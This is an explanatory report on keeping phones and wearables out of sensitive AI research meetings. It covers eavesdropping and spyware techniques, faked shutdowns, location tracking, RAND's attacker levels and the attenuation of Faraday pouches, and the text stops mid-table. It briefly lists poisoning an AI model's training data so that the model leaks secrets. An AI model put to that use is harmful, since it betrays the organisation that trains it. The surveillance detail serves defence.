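# Phone Battery Removal and Personal Device Bans in Sensitive AI Research Meetings

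## How conversations leak and who tries to hear them

A group that is about to discuss a secret should leave its phones, watches, earbuds, smart glasses and fitness trackers outside the room. These are all personal devices, meaning privately owned electronics that can record, store or transmit information. They can capture a conversation with or without their owner's knowledge, and nobody else at the table can tell by looking whether one is doing so. Governments have long imposed this rule on rooms where officials handle classified intelligence. AI companies have adopted it more recently, because their researchers now discuss techniques that competitors and foreign intelligence services have good reason to want.

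People without phones miss calls from home and cannot check a figure or a calendar, so few organisations would want the rule for every meeting. To decide when it is worth the inconvenience, an organisation needs some idea of what information could leak from a meeting and who could get it.

### What a meeting can lose

A phone on a table can record a conversation without its owner's involvement. Hot-miking means switching on a device's microphone without the owner's knowledge to hear the room. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists many other ways to eavesdrop. In 2018 security researchers disclosed flaws in Crestron touch panels, then common in conference rooms, that could have turned the panels into covert monitors. In late 2025 a flaw in a Google protocol for Bluetooth let strangers pair with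 other people's audio devices and listen in. Some methods need no device in the room. One handheld directional microphone has a stated range of 150 metres, and in 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet vibrating with the sound.

An observer can capture what is on whiteboards, slides and laptop screens with a phone camera, smart glasses, a hacked security camera or a telescope across the street. Often the observer needs no equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hackers working with permission tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

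A phone can also reveal a meeting without recording any of it. It connects to nearby masts, and many of its apps send its location to advertisers along with an advertising identifier, a code that stands in for the owner's name. This code can be linked back to the owner. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) describes a group that researchers have named Dark Cartographer, which exploited weaknesses in mobile carriers to match advertising identifiers to phone numbers. Someone with both the location data and the means to identify the owners could see the phones of a company's chief executive and its four best cryptographers arrive at one address on a Sunday, and could infer that they were meeting. Storing phones in a locker at the meeting-room door does not prevent this, because the phones have still travelled to the building.

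Information can also leave in a bag or pocket, on a laptop, a USB stick or a phone holding photographs of documents. The thief may not want the data. In one case from 2024, a US Navy contractor took computers and hard drives, some of them associated with sensitive systems, and resold them. Devices brought in can also be a threat. A USB cable sold for about $180 contains a hidden chip that gives a remote attacker control of the computer it is plugged into. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who then directed a research centre at RAND, guaranteed that if someone left such a cable on a technology company's cable shelf, somebody would plug it in.

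### How a phone becomes a listening device

A phone app normally needs the owner's permission to use the microphone. An attacker can get around this by tricking the owner into agreeing or by breaking into the phone without the owner's help. An attacker who owns the phone can grant the permission themselves.

The trick is usually an app that looks useful. In *UltraMob* (2026), Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian association that studies digital surveillance, analyzed a spyware package aimed at Italian phone users. The Android version came from fake support pages for mobile operators. A fake hospital page used consent forms for sharing medical data as a pretext to request sensitive permissions. The iPhone version posed as a tool for checking mobile coverage. It stayed dormant until the user ran a separate shortcut and redeemed a code, which may explain how it passed Apple's review. Apple removed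 it after six months in the App Store, according to *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (The Hacker News, 2026). Installing apps only from the official store is still good advice, but it would not have protected an iPhone owner who fell for this app.

Breaking into a phone without any action by its owner takes more skill. Phones automatically prepare incoming messages, decode pictures and load advertisements on web pages. If the code that does this has a flaw, a specially malformed message or picture can make the phone run an attacker's instructions, which security researchers call a zero-click attack. The instructions install spyware that can switch on the microphone and send the recording out over the phone's own data connection. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one such spyware package, LANDFALL, which attackers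 delivered to Samsung phones inside image files. It could record from the microphone, track location and collect photos, contacts and call logs. Samsung had fixed the flaw in April 2025, before the research appeared.

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known spyware of this type and is still being used against people. *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an infection through Apple's iMessage. In *Targeting Democracy* (2026), the Citizen Lab, a research institute that examines phones for spyware, concluded with high confidence that the rector of the University of Belgrade had been hacked with Pegasus that year.

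The most fully documented recent case used online advertising. In October 2026 Smalley described parallel investigations by the Citizen Lab and Confiant, an ad-technology security company. Both led to Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that presents itself as an advertising business. According to the investigators, its platform placed ads on ordinary websites and apps, identified the devices loading them, and ran malicious code on chosen targets' devices as the ads appeared. The spyware could record calls, turn on microphones and copy messages and emails. The attackers infected devices used by at least 45 journalists at Al Jazeera. The Citizen Lab links the operation to Candiru, a spyware company that the US Commerce Department blacklisted in 2021.

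Over four months the ads appeared on nearly 200,000 websites, and Confiant found signs of them on networks at the US Department of Defense and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An ad appearing on a device does not mean the device was infected, and the investigators did not report how many officials' devices the spyware reached. The known victims in these zero-click cases include journalists, activists, academics, embassy staff and government officials. The published accounts mention no AI researchers, but that is weak reassurance, because groups such as the Citizen Lab look mainly at civil society and the same software works on anybody's phone.

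The remaining possibility requires no spyware. Someone at the meeting can open a recording app and put the phone face down on the table. Software updates can't prevent this, because the person is an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example about insiders that also applies to meetings. If a company is 98 percent sure of each person it trusts with a secret, and it trusts 50 people, the chance that all of them deserve that trust is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, but the example shows why limiting the number of people invited is itself a security measure.

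### Why AI secrets leak through talk

Until recently, most discussion of AI security concerned model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The largest models' weights fill terabytes, too much data for anyone to pass on in conversation. RAND (2024), in its earlier study of how to protect weights, judged that their size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. A company can keep the weights on servers, forbid copies on laptops and restrict how staff use them.

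Algorithmic insights are a different kind of secret. They are the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, such as a better way to clean training data, a change to a model's architecture or a cheaper method of running a finished model. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a sentence or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, which is so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Half an hour of talk at about 150 words a minute comes to 4,500 words, or less than 30 kilobytes of plain text, and a terabyte is more than thirty million times larger.

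The small secret can also be the more useful one to steal. Stolen weights work immediately, but they amount to one model that newer models will overtake, while a training method improves every model the thief later builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who had learned of it before publication would have gained no working model, but would have had a lasting advantage in building them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

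A training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, although they could sell it to someone who has them. Many insights also go stale, and an elaborate effort to hide a trick makes little sense if a rival is likely to find it within weeks.

Because insights can be overheard or seen, there are more ways to steal them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 methods of attack, six of which they added specifically for insights. Three of the six involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside a building, devices planted inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. Two more are getting insights from former employees and drawing them out of staff through skilled questioning. The last is tampering with an AI model's training data so that the model leaks secrets.

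The experts RAND consulted worried most about leaks through people. There were only twenty experts, just one of them an AI researcher, and their ratings are informed judgments rather than counts of actual thefts. They disagreed about physical precautions. Some of those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence work mostly considered them essential against states. This may be partly because intelligence officers have seen such attacks and most corporate security teams have not. Either way, a company that collects phones at the door but lets its researchers talk freely at conference dinners is neglecting the kind of leak that worried these experts most.

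### Who might be listening

A defence that stops a hobbyist may do nothing against an intelligence agency. RAND sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, each defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Resources for one operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for easy targets |
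| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | A criminal syndicate, an industrial spy or a disgruntled researcher |
| 4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| 5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | One of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

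Two real operations illustrate the upper levels. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in a software company's updates. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers then chose more than 200 of them and worked through each by hand, and had about 14 months of undetected access. That fits at least level 4. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, is a plausible example of level 5, since the attackers set up front companies and broke into five suppliers before they reached the target.

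Prices give a rough idea of where zero-click spyware belongs on this scale. A zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million depending on the platform, according to figures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take from RAND's earlier work. The most expensive would cost at least twice a level 3 group's whole budget, while a level 4 operation could afford several. Companies such as Candiru make the boundary between these levels less clear, because a customer who rents finished spyware needs far less skill than its builders.

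Insiders fit the scale awkwardly because they have little money or equipment but already attend the meetings. RAND puts them at level 3 because defending against them takes about as much effort as defending against organised criminals.

Each of the five insight security levels is a set of measures meant to stop the attacker level with the same number, and each includes everything in the levels below it. Levels 1 and 2 consist of good ordinary practice, such as encrypting devices, centrally managing phones that connect to work systems, and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 bars personally owned devices from research systems and requires that nobody can see screens or whiteboards through the windows. At level 4, staff must leave phones and watches in storage outside designated research areas, and they discuss the most sensitive insights only in acoustically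 isolated rooms. Level 5 takes its physical standard from the SCIF, or Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a US government room or building accredited for the most restricted intelligence. RAND says levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" all or most of their attackers, but it claims only that someone could plausibly say the same of level 5.

This scheme leaves a gap for anyone planning a meeting, because a colleague who records on purpose is a level 3 attacker, but RAND's measures for insights do not keep phones out of the room until level 4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect organisations to set their own priorities rather than treat the levels as a compliance checklist. A company can reasonably start collecting phones early, since this is a small burden compared with most level 4 measures, such as shielded rooms and approval for foreign travel.

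### Three meetings

A team of AI engineers can keep their phones with them in a weekly meeting about deadlines, holiday cover and a broken test server. Most of what they say will be worthless in two weeks, and the most likely attacker is an opportunist at level 1 or 2 who would rather steal a password than listen to the meeting. The useful precautions are up-to-date software, managed devices and a habit of moving the conversation elsewhere if someone starts to explain an unreleased technique. That habit matters because routine meetings drift, and people seldom notice when the subject becomes sensitive.

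On Wednesday, twelve researchers review a training method that their company has not published. It fits on one whiteboard, it would work on a competitor's models as well as their own, and nobody outside is likely to find it for a year. A competitor might pay for it, so the main threat is a tempted colleague or an industrial spy, though a state might well be interested too. Using Nevo's illustrative figure of a 98 percent chance that each person is trustworthy, the chance that at least one of the twelve is not is about one in five. The meeting calls for insight security level 3, plus the phone rule from level 4. The organiser should invite fewer people, have everyone leave personal devices outside, cover the windows and wipe the board at the end. If the company believes that a foreign intelligence service is after its methods, the rest of level 4 also applies, starting with its requirements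 for the room.

The Friday meeting is a briefing on a serious security flaw in software that the company and many others use. RAND designed its levels for algorithmic insights, but the same reasoning applies here by analogy. An attacker could learn where to look from a single sentence and, unlike with a training method, could use the information without a data centre. States collect such flaws, and Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations require researchers with a presence in the country to report vulnerabilities to the government, which passes them to its offensive hacking organisations. The adversary is therefore probably at level 4, so the briefing should be held in a level 4 room, with no personal devices, no wireless network, good acoustic isolation and no more people than are needed to fix the problem.

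Here too, who attends the meeting is a secret. If the phones of the company's incident team and its general counsel all arrive at one building at ten at night, an observer with location data can guess that something has gone wrong, so it is better for the phones to stay wherever their owners would normally be. Most of these precautions can end once the affected systems are fixed, but the training method from Wednesday will need protecting for much longer.

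## Switching a phone off and removing its battery

The organiser of Wednesday's meeting could let the twelve researchers keep their phones and ask everyone to switch them off. That costs nothing, and anyone who complies can't leave a recording app running by accident. But the organiser's only evidence that a phone was off would be its dark screen, and a phone with a dark screen can be in several states. The table shows what can still work in each state, assuming that an attacker may have infected the phone beforehand. "Apparently off" means that malicious software has faked the shutdown.

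| State | Microphone | Motion and other sensors | Storage | Radios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Works | Work | Saves new data | Work |
| Airplane mode | Works | Work | Saves new data | Mostly off on a healthy phone, but spyware can turn them on |
| Apparently off | Works | Work | Saves new data | Work |
| Truly off | Off | Off | Keeps old data only | Short-range radios stay on in some phones |
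| Without power | Off | Off | Keeps old data only | Off |

Locking a phone mainly limits what a stranger who picks it up can do with it. The phone stays connected, and spyware or an app with permission to use the microphone can go on recording. Some warnings about phones recording people are wrong. An iPhone feature called Live Listen relays sound from the phone to its owner's earphones, to help people hear in noisy places, and the owner has to start it. Tech Times UK's *ICE Reportedly Warned Its Own Staff That Apple Was Spying on Them* (2026) describes notices that reached several offices of Homeland Security Investigations, a US law enforcement agency, and falsely claimed that the feature recorded nearby conversations and sent transcripts to Apple. The agency corrected the one notice it acknowledged.

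Airplane mode is a software setting meant to turn off a phone's radios. In *Against the Law* (2016), Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, and Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, called it a "soft switch" because the icon on the screen doesn't necessarily match the state of the hardware. They wrote that spyware can turn on the radios while the icon still shows airplane mode.

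Even on a phone that hasn't been hacked, airplane mode doesn't turn off every radio. Huang and Snowden noted that iPhones had kept GPS on in airplane mode since iOS 8.2. The NSA's *Limiting Location Data Exposure* (2026), a guide mainly for people who use US defence and national security systems, tells readers to check separately that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth are off. It tells iPhone users to do this in the Settings app, because the quick controls may not work as expected.

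Airplane mode doesn't disable the microphone or storage, so a phone could record a whole meeting and send the file once it reconnects. Speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second is clear enough to transcribe, and an hour of it takes up about 7 megabytes, roughly as much as two or three photographs. The NSA warns that motion and air-pressure sensors gather enough data to work out where a phone has been even with every radio off, and that the phone may transmit the stored readings when it reconnects.

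### Listening through a phone that looks off

The belief that a switched-off phone can be used to listen to a room owes much to an FBI investigation of the Genovese crime family in New York. In July 2003 the crew of John Ardito, a senior member of the family, found FBI microphones in three of the restaurants where they met. By then they were also meeting in a dozen other restaurants, and in cars, a doctor's office, a boat and the street. A judge let the FBI install a listening device in Ardito's mobile phone, and later another in the phone of Peter Peluso, a lawyer who carried messages for the family. The government eventually collected hundreds of hours of conversation. In *United States v. Tomero*, Kaplan (2006), the judge who upheld this surveillance, wrote that the device in Ardito's phone "functioned whether the phone was powered on or off".

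Kaplan did not explain how the device worked, but he wrote that agents "installed" it and "removed" it when Peluso began to cooperate, which sounds like hardware. James Atkinson, a counter-surveillance specialist quoted in RCR Wireless' *Roving bugs* (2006), said that agents had not physically installed anything and could exploit phones with the help of the mobile carriers. Taking the battery out would not stop a hardware bug with its own power supply, but it would stop software, which would need the phone to be running even when the blank screen made it look off.

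Some handsets of the time were not completely inactive when switched off. Certain Nokia models, for example, would turn on to sound an alarm. Kaplan wrote only that the device worked whether or not Peluso's phone was "in use", which is true of almost any bug.

AP's *Judge favors feds in cellphone bug ruling* (2006) reports that in an earlier, similar ruling, a different judge in New York approved a bug in the phone of a suspected member of the Gambino family and allowed agents to use it anywhere, even when the phone was not on. The two cases are good evidence that the FBI turned suspects' phones into room microphones, but they tell us little about what a phone can do after a real shutdown. The handsets are also more than twenty years old.

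*Tomero* shows meeting organisers that being careful on phone calls does not protect conversations held near the phone. The FBI had already tapped calls on both phones but learned little, because the two men watched what they said on them. The men still carried the phones into their private conversations, which was enough for the bugs to work.

A phone that appears to be off could still listen if software had faked the shutdown. Snowden claimed in a 2014 television interview that malicious software could make an iPhone appear off while it was transmitting, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Edward Snowden created a device to tell if your iPhone's radios*. Jamf's *Persistence without “persistence”* (2022) describes NoReboot, a program that researchers publicly demonstrated in January 2022 on an iPhone already under their control. When the user tried to switch the phone off in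 the normal way, the program intercepted the request, blanked the screen and suppressed ringing, vibration, the response to touch and the camera indicator. The phone stayed on and connected to the internet, and the researchers could watch and listen through it. When the user tried to turn the phone back on, the program displayed the start-up logo but restarted only part of the system, which allowed the program to keep running.

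An attacker would need another way into the phone, such as a zero-click attack, before using NoReboot. The researchers argued that Apple could not patch it because it deceives the user rather than exploiting a flaw that lets software survive a restart. They found no easy way to block a forced restart, in which the user presses a sequence of buttons and holds the last one until the logo appears. But malware could show the logo a few seconds early, so the user would let go before the phone restarts.

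There is little evidence that anyone has used the trick against a real target. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in *The Problem with Mobile Phones* (2018) that software of this kind existed for at least some devices, but that little was known about how well it worked or how widely it had been used. Fossaceca (2023) listed NoReboot as a theoretical technique in slides for the Black Hat Europe security conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued more generally in *Faking an iPhone Reboot* (2022) that people could know the power or camera was off when a physical button cut it, but can never be sure once software controls the button.

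A genuine shutdown stops the microphone, at least on the phones that researchers have examined most closely. Classen, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Evil Never Sleeps*, analysed what iPhones do after shutdown. Some radio chips stay powered, but sound from the microphone passes through a processor that uses too much power to run in that state. The researchers concluded that nobody could build a hidden microphone by sending speech from that processor to one of those chips. An iPhone that appears to be off but is picking up sound is therefore almost certainly still on.

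Switching a phone off can also remove spyware. Much iPhone spyware has lived only in working memory, which a real restart clears. The attacker can infect the phone again, but doing so takes effort and risks discovery each time.

### Finding a phone that is off

In July 2013 the Washington Post reported that by September 2004 the NSA had a technique for finding mobile phones even when they were turned off. Special operations troops called it "The Find", and members of the unit said it had given them thousands of new targets, including insurgents in Iraq. The claim took up a couple of sentences in a much longer article and concerned only finding phones, not listening through them. Schwartz (2013) remarked in *Can The NSA Really Track Turned-Off Cellphones?* that the answer depends on what one means by "track", "phone" and "off".

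The campaign group Privacy International asked eight makers of phones and phone software how a switched-off phone could be tracked. *Tech companies respond to reports of NSA tracking switched-off mobile phones* reports the four replies, from Ericsson, Google, Nokia and Samsung. The companies said they tried to switch off nearly every component at shutdown, and that tracking a phone after that would probably require malware on it. Google added that no part of its Android operating system stays on or emits a signal when the phone is off. Because Google's statement covered only the operating system, a separate radio chip might still run without it.

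Since iOS 15, the iPhone software released in 2021, Apple has designed some iPhones to remain findable after shutdown. Classen and colleagues found that as the phone shuts down, its software loads 96 identifying codes onto the Bluetooth chip and then stops. The chip, which still has power, broadcasts each code for 15 minutes, so the beacon lasts 24 hours. Other people's Apple devices pick up the code, encrypt their own location so that only the phone's owner can read it, and send the encrypted location to Apple. If the phone shuts down because its battery is low, the beacon stops after just over five hours.

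Two other short-range radios can stay on after a low-battery shutdown. The contactless payment chip works for up to five hours, but it turns off if the user switches the phone off deliberately. The radio that measures short distances precisely can stay on standby so that the phone still works as a car key.

The codes change too often for a stranger passing by to track one phone for long. The owner can decline the beacon when switching the phone off by hand, but it starts automatically if the phone shuts down because its battery is low. Classen and colleagues found that the Bluetooth chip did not check whether Apple or the chip's maker had approved the code it was running. They loaded altered code onto an iPhone 12 and an iPhone SE whose built-in restrictions they had already removed. An attacker with that much control could make the chip broadcast a second set of codes after shutdown that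 the attacker could read without the owner noticing anything unusual. Declining the beacon would not help, because malware could switch it back on.

Apple now offers people who lose their phones a milder form of what the NSA reportedly did in 2004 by unknown means. The laboratory work covers the iPhone 11, 12 and 13 and a few older models, with software from early 2022. Apple read the paper before publication and had no comments on its contents. Later phones may behave differently, but the NSA still warns in its guide, updated in April 2026, that turning a phone off may not be enough if someone has compromised it.

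### Taking the battery out

A phone's chips can't run without power, whatever software is on them, so removing the battery is more reliable than any setting or button. The owner also doesn't have to judge whether the phone has really shut down. Jamf's post ends by endorsing another researcher's advice that a phone is certain to be off only when its battery has been removed.

Battery removal still leaves three gaps. The first is a hardware bug with its own power supply. If the FBI's device in Ardito's phone was of this kind, it would have kept working after the battery was removed. Planting such a bug takes time alone with the phone, so the threat comes from someone targeting a particular person, and most meetings can ignore it.

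Ordinary spyware is enough to exploit the other two gaps. A phone can record until it loses power, and people tend to start discussing the subject of a meeting in the lift or while finding their seats. The recording stays in storage, and the phone can upload it when the battery goes back in and the phone reconnects. If the owner reinserts the battery in the corridor, the microphone can also pick up what people say on their way out. A strict organiser would have all batteries removed before anyone reaches the building and kept out until everyone has left.

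In practice, almost nobody can remove an ordinary phone's battery at a meeting-room door. Manufacturers now seal most phones with adhesive, so reaching the battery usually means softening the glue with heat, prising the case open and unplugging a fragile connector. Afterwards, the phone may no longer keep water out. A few rugged and repair-friendly models still have a battery that comes out by hand.

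European law will change this less than some headlines suggest. The EU's Batteries Regulation requires that users be able to readily remove and replace the portable batteries in the products they buy "at any time during the lifetime of the product", as Cooley's *European Commission Publishes Guidance on EU Batteries Regulation Removability Requirements* (2025) quotes. The European Commission says the duty applies from 18 February 2027.

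Under this law, a battery can count as removable even if taking it out requires commercially available tools. It does not count if removal requires heat, solvents, proprietary tools, or specialised tools that the maker does not supply free with the product. The European Commission (2025) describes the intended user as an adult with no particular experience of changing batteries. A phone held shut by a few ordinary screws would comply, but its owner would not want to open it before every meeting.

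Many phones won't have to go that far, because the EU has separate ecodesign rules for smartphones and tablets. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the Commission's scientific service, expected these rules to decide how replaceable a phone battery must be, while the Batteries Regulation would still govern spare parts and software that blocks replacement batteries. The campaign group Right to Repair Europe complained that the Commission's guidelines gave the ecodesign rules priority, and so exempted phones that pass certain tests of battery life and waterproofing. According to the technology site devtake, the main threshold is that the battery must keep at least 80 percent of its capacity after 1,000 full charges, and independent professionals must be able to repair the phone. The site expects most flagship phones to qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines to facilitate the harmonised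 application of provisions on the removability* (2026) are dated 14 July 2026, so a buyer who cares about this should check the current wording.

These rules are meant to support repair and recycling. An organisation that wanted staff phones with batteries that come out in seconds would have to choose the models itself, and it could not choose visitors' phones.

### Switches and monitors

A switch that physically breaks the circuit to the microphone would give much of the benefit of removing the battery without the trouble. Classen and colleagues point out that closing the lid of a MacBook disconnects its microphone, and they suggest giving phones a similar switch for the battery. Huang and Snowden found that the iPhone 6's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module had a pin for disabling its radios in hardware, but Apple had left the pin unconnected. A few phones made for privacy enthusiasts have microphone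 switches.

Such a switch is useful to someone who worries about spyware on their own phone, but it does less to protect a meeting. Depending on the model, the camera, motion sensors and radios may still work. Someone who wants to record won't use the switch, and the organiser would have to know every phone model in the room to tell whether each switch was in the right position.

Huang and Snowden proposed another approach in 2016, for journalists in war zones. They assumed that a state could infect any phone, and that nobody should trust what an infected phone reports about its own state. Their device would look like a battery case for the iPhone 6. A thin strip of wiring would run into the phone through the SIM card slot and connect to test points on the circuit board. A separate processor in the case would monitor the signals there and sound an alarm if a radio came on when it should be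 off. The wires that configure the cellular radio carry constant traffic in normal use and none in airplane mode, so any traffic in airplane mode would be suspicious. The case might also cut the phone's power.

They considered simpler methods and rejected them. A receiver held near the phone can detect transmissions, but it would miss malware that records the phone's position and sends it later. Jamming takes a lot of power and can itself reveal the user's location. When they cut off the Wi-Fi antenna, the phone could still detect a base station in the same room.

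The design was meant to protect a journalist's location, and it covered only the radios. Huang and Snowden said they could extend the work to microphones and cameras, but the version they described would not have set off the alarm if a phone in airplane mode recorded a meeting and kept the file. The device was still at the design stage when The Christian Science Monitor reported on it. Newer phones would also be harder to adapt. Classen and colleagues note that since the iPhone 11, the main circuit board has been two layers soldered together, which makes it riskier to open.

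These tools are all meant to show what a phone is doing. An organiser who keeps phones out of earshot does not need to know, because a phone in a distant room cannot pick up the meeting, whether it is locked, in airplane mode or in a faked shutdown. EFF suggests leaving everyone's phones in another room for this reason. It is also the only measure described so far that a colleague can check without knowing anything about phones, by seeing that there are none on the table.

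### What a silent phone gives away

A phone left in the next room can still reveal who attended a meeting, even though it can't pick up the conversation. Whenever a phone has a connection, the mobile operator can estimate its location from its signal strength at different masts. EFF's *Mobile Phones* puts the usual accuracy at about one kilometre with three masts, though some newer networks can obtain the phone's exact GPS coordinates. A government can also ask for a "tower dump", a list of every phone in an area at a given time. The Ukrainian government reportedly used one in 2014 to list the phones at a protest.

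Records like these can show relationships as well as places. In December 2013 the Washington Post reported on an NSA tool called CO-TRAVELER, which searched location records for phones that moved together or followed one another. Operators hold the data, but other people can get it too. The NSA's guide mentions operators that have sold near-real-time locations. It also warns that anyone can buy a fake base station, and that phones will join it automatically if it has the strongest signal.

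A phone that is switched off stops adding to the operator's records, but those records still show when it went off. EFF gives the example of ten people who travel to the same building and all switch off their phones at the same time. Someone looking at the operator's data might conclude that the ten had met and that they thought the meeting was sensitive. If they all switch their phones on again two hours later, the data also shows how long the meeting lasted.

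A rough calculation shows how strong this signal is. Suppose people switch their phones off once a day, at random times. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so the chance that two particular colleagues switch off in the same period as a third is (1/288)², or about one in 83,000. With twelve phones, a coincidence is practically impossible. Real people don't switch off at random, and EFF notes that the start of a film or the departure of a plane also leads people to switch their phones off together. But an analyst could quickly rule out those explanations for a dozen AI researchers in an office block on a Wednesday morning.

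Putting the phones in shielded pouches at the door has the same drawback, since they all drop off the network in the same place at the same time. The Civil Liberties Defense Center, a US group that gives legal support to activists, calls this the worst option. It recommends that people leave their phones at home or, failing that, put them in the pouches before setting out and take them out only after they have gone somewhere else. It also suggests giving phones to flatmates to take to the bar where everyone usually goes.

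That is more effort than most companies will want to make, and for many meetings a simpler version works better. The phone's record on the day of the meeting should look like its record on any other day. On a weekday, researchers' phones are normally switched on at their desks. If the meeting is in the same building and the desks are out of earshot, they should leave their phones there, still on. The operator then sees twelve people at work, and anyone who calls hears a normal ringing tone. Switching the phones off would add no protection and would show when the meeting took place.

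When the meeting is somewhere unusual, such as a Sunday gathering at a rented house, the same reasoning favors leaving phones at home, since any phone taken on the journey reveals its owner's movements. For sensitive missions, the NSA's guide similarly recommends leaving every wireless device, including personal ones, at a non-sensitive place from which nobody could predict the real destination, and travelling in vehicles without wireless connections if possible. Separate homes are better than a shared car park, because if everyone leaves their phone at the same place, location records will show the group assembling there.

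A phone left at home may still suggest that its owner is away. If the owner answers messages within minutes all weekend and then ignores them for four hours, the silence is a small break in the pattern. An attacker who has infected the phone can also see that it has not moved. Watches and fitness trackers need to stay behind too, since a watch with its own cellular connection can reveal the journey that leaving the phone at home was meant to hide.

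How much of this is worth doing depends on whether the attendance list is secret. The list for Wednesday's review of a training method mostly isn't, since the twelve researchers work together every day and any competitor could guess their names. They can leave their phones on their desks, and the one person who has to keep a phone nearby can reasonably switch it off instead. The list for Friday's briefing on the software flaw is secret, so everyone's phone should stay in its usual place, switched on.

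## Shielded pouches and boxes for phones

Organisers can offer a shielded pouch to a visitor who has come straight from the airport and can't leave a phone at home or at a desk. The pouch, also called a Faraday bag, is made of conductive material that weakens radio signals to and from the device inside. Rigid boxes work the same way, and the AI company Safe Superintelligence reportedly has visitors leave their phones in one. Unlike airplane mode, shielding works no matter what software is on the phone. But it blocks very little sound, so a phone in a pouch on the table can still record the whole meeting.

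### How shielding works

A radio wave that hits a sheet of metal or metal-coated fabric drives electric currents across the surface. Those currents create their own field, which tends to cancel the wave. In Compliance Magazine's *Shielding to Prevent Radiation* explains that the cancellation depends on the currents flowing freely. A slot obstructs them, and its length matters much more than its width. A long, hair-thin gap along a badly closed flap can leak as effectively as an antenna of the same length would transmit.

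Interference Technology's *Large aperture arrays can present special shielding challenges* gives a worst-case estimate of how much a slot still weakens a signal, in decibels (dB):

slot attenuation = k × log10(λ / 2L)

Here λ is the wavelength, L is the length of the slot, and k is between 20 and 40 depending on the slot's shape. The calculated shielding falls to zero once the slot is half a wavelength long. The wavelength is 33 cm for a 900 MHz phone signal and 5 cm for a 6 GHz Wi-Fi signal. With k at 20, a pouch with a 2 cm slot weakens the phone signal by about 18 dB but the Wi-Fi signal by only 2 dB, so a pouch that stops calls may still leak Wi-Fi.

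For the same reason, a pouch made of good shielding fabric may still shield a phone poorly. *Tailorable, Lightweight and Superelastic Liquid Metal Monoliths for Multifunctional Electromagnetic Interference Shielding* found that the quality of a shield's seal against its frame mattered more than its material.

### How much attenuation is enough

Attenuation is how much a barrier weakens a signal:

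attenuation in dB = 10 × log10(power in / power out)

A pouch with 60 dB of attenuation lets through a millionth of the signal's power, and one with 80 dB lets through a hundred-millionth. Radio receivers can work with extremely faint signals, so what gets through may still be usable.

Suppose a phone transmits at 900 MHz with a power of 23 dBm, which is about a fifth of a watt (dBm means decibels relative to one milliwatt). The receiver needs at least -100 dBm. If both antennas are simple ones that favor no direction and nothing stands between them, the maximum range is:

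range = (λ / 4π) × 10^((transmitted power − power needed − attenuation) / 20)

Without a pouch, the exponent is 123/20 and the range is about 37 km. Every 20 dB of attenuation divides the range by ten, so a pouch that provides 60 dB reduces it to 37 metres, and one that provides 80 dB reduces it to just under 4 metres.

Walls and interference make real ranges much shorter, but a directional antenna can extend them. In theory, one that adds 20 dB would restore the 37-metre range to a phone in an 80 dB pouch.

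### What the tests found

The security researcher Matt Blaze, in *Testing Phone-Sized Faraday Bags*, measured three commercial pouches and three homemade alternatives. He placed a small signal generator 30 cm from a receiver's antenna, inside a shielded chamber that kept out stray signals. He recorded the signal strength at six frequencies from 1 to 6 GHz, then repeated the measurements with the generator inside each enclosure. The difference was the attenuation, which he considered accurate to within about 10 dB. The last column of the table applies the range formula to his 1 GHz results, which should be close to those at 900 MHz.

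| Enclosure | Attenuation at 1 GHz | Attenuation at 6 GHz | Theoretical range at 900 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded antistatic bag | 7 dB | 9 dB | 17 km |
| Metal cookie tin | 39 dB | 29 dB | 430 m |
| EDEC Window pouch | 101 dB | 67 dB | Under 1 m |
| EDEC OffGrid pouch | 102 dB | 89 dB | Under 1 m |
| Mission Darkness Window pouch | 105 dB | 97 dB | Under 1 m |

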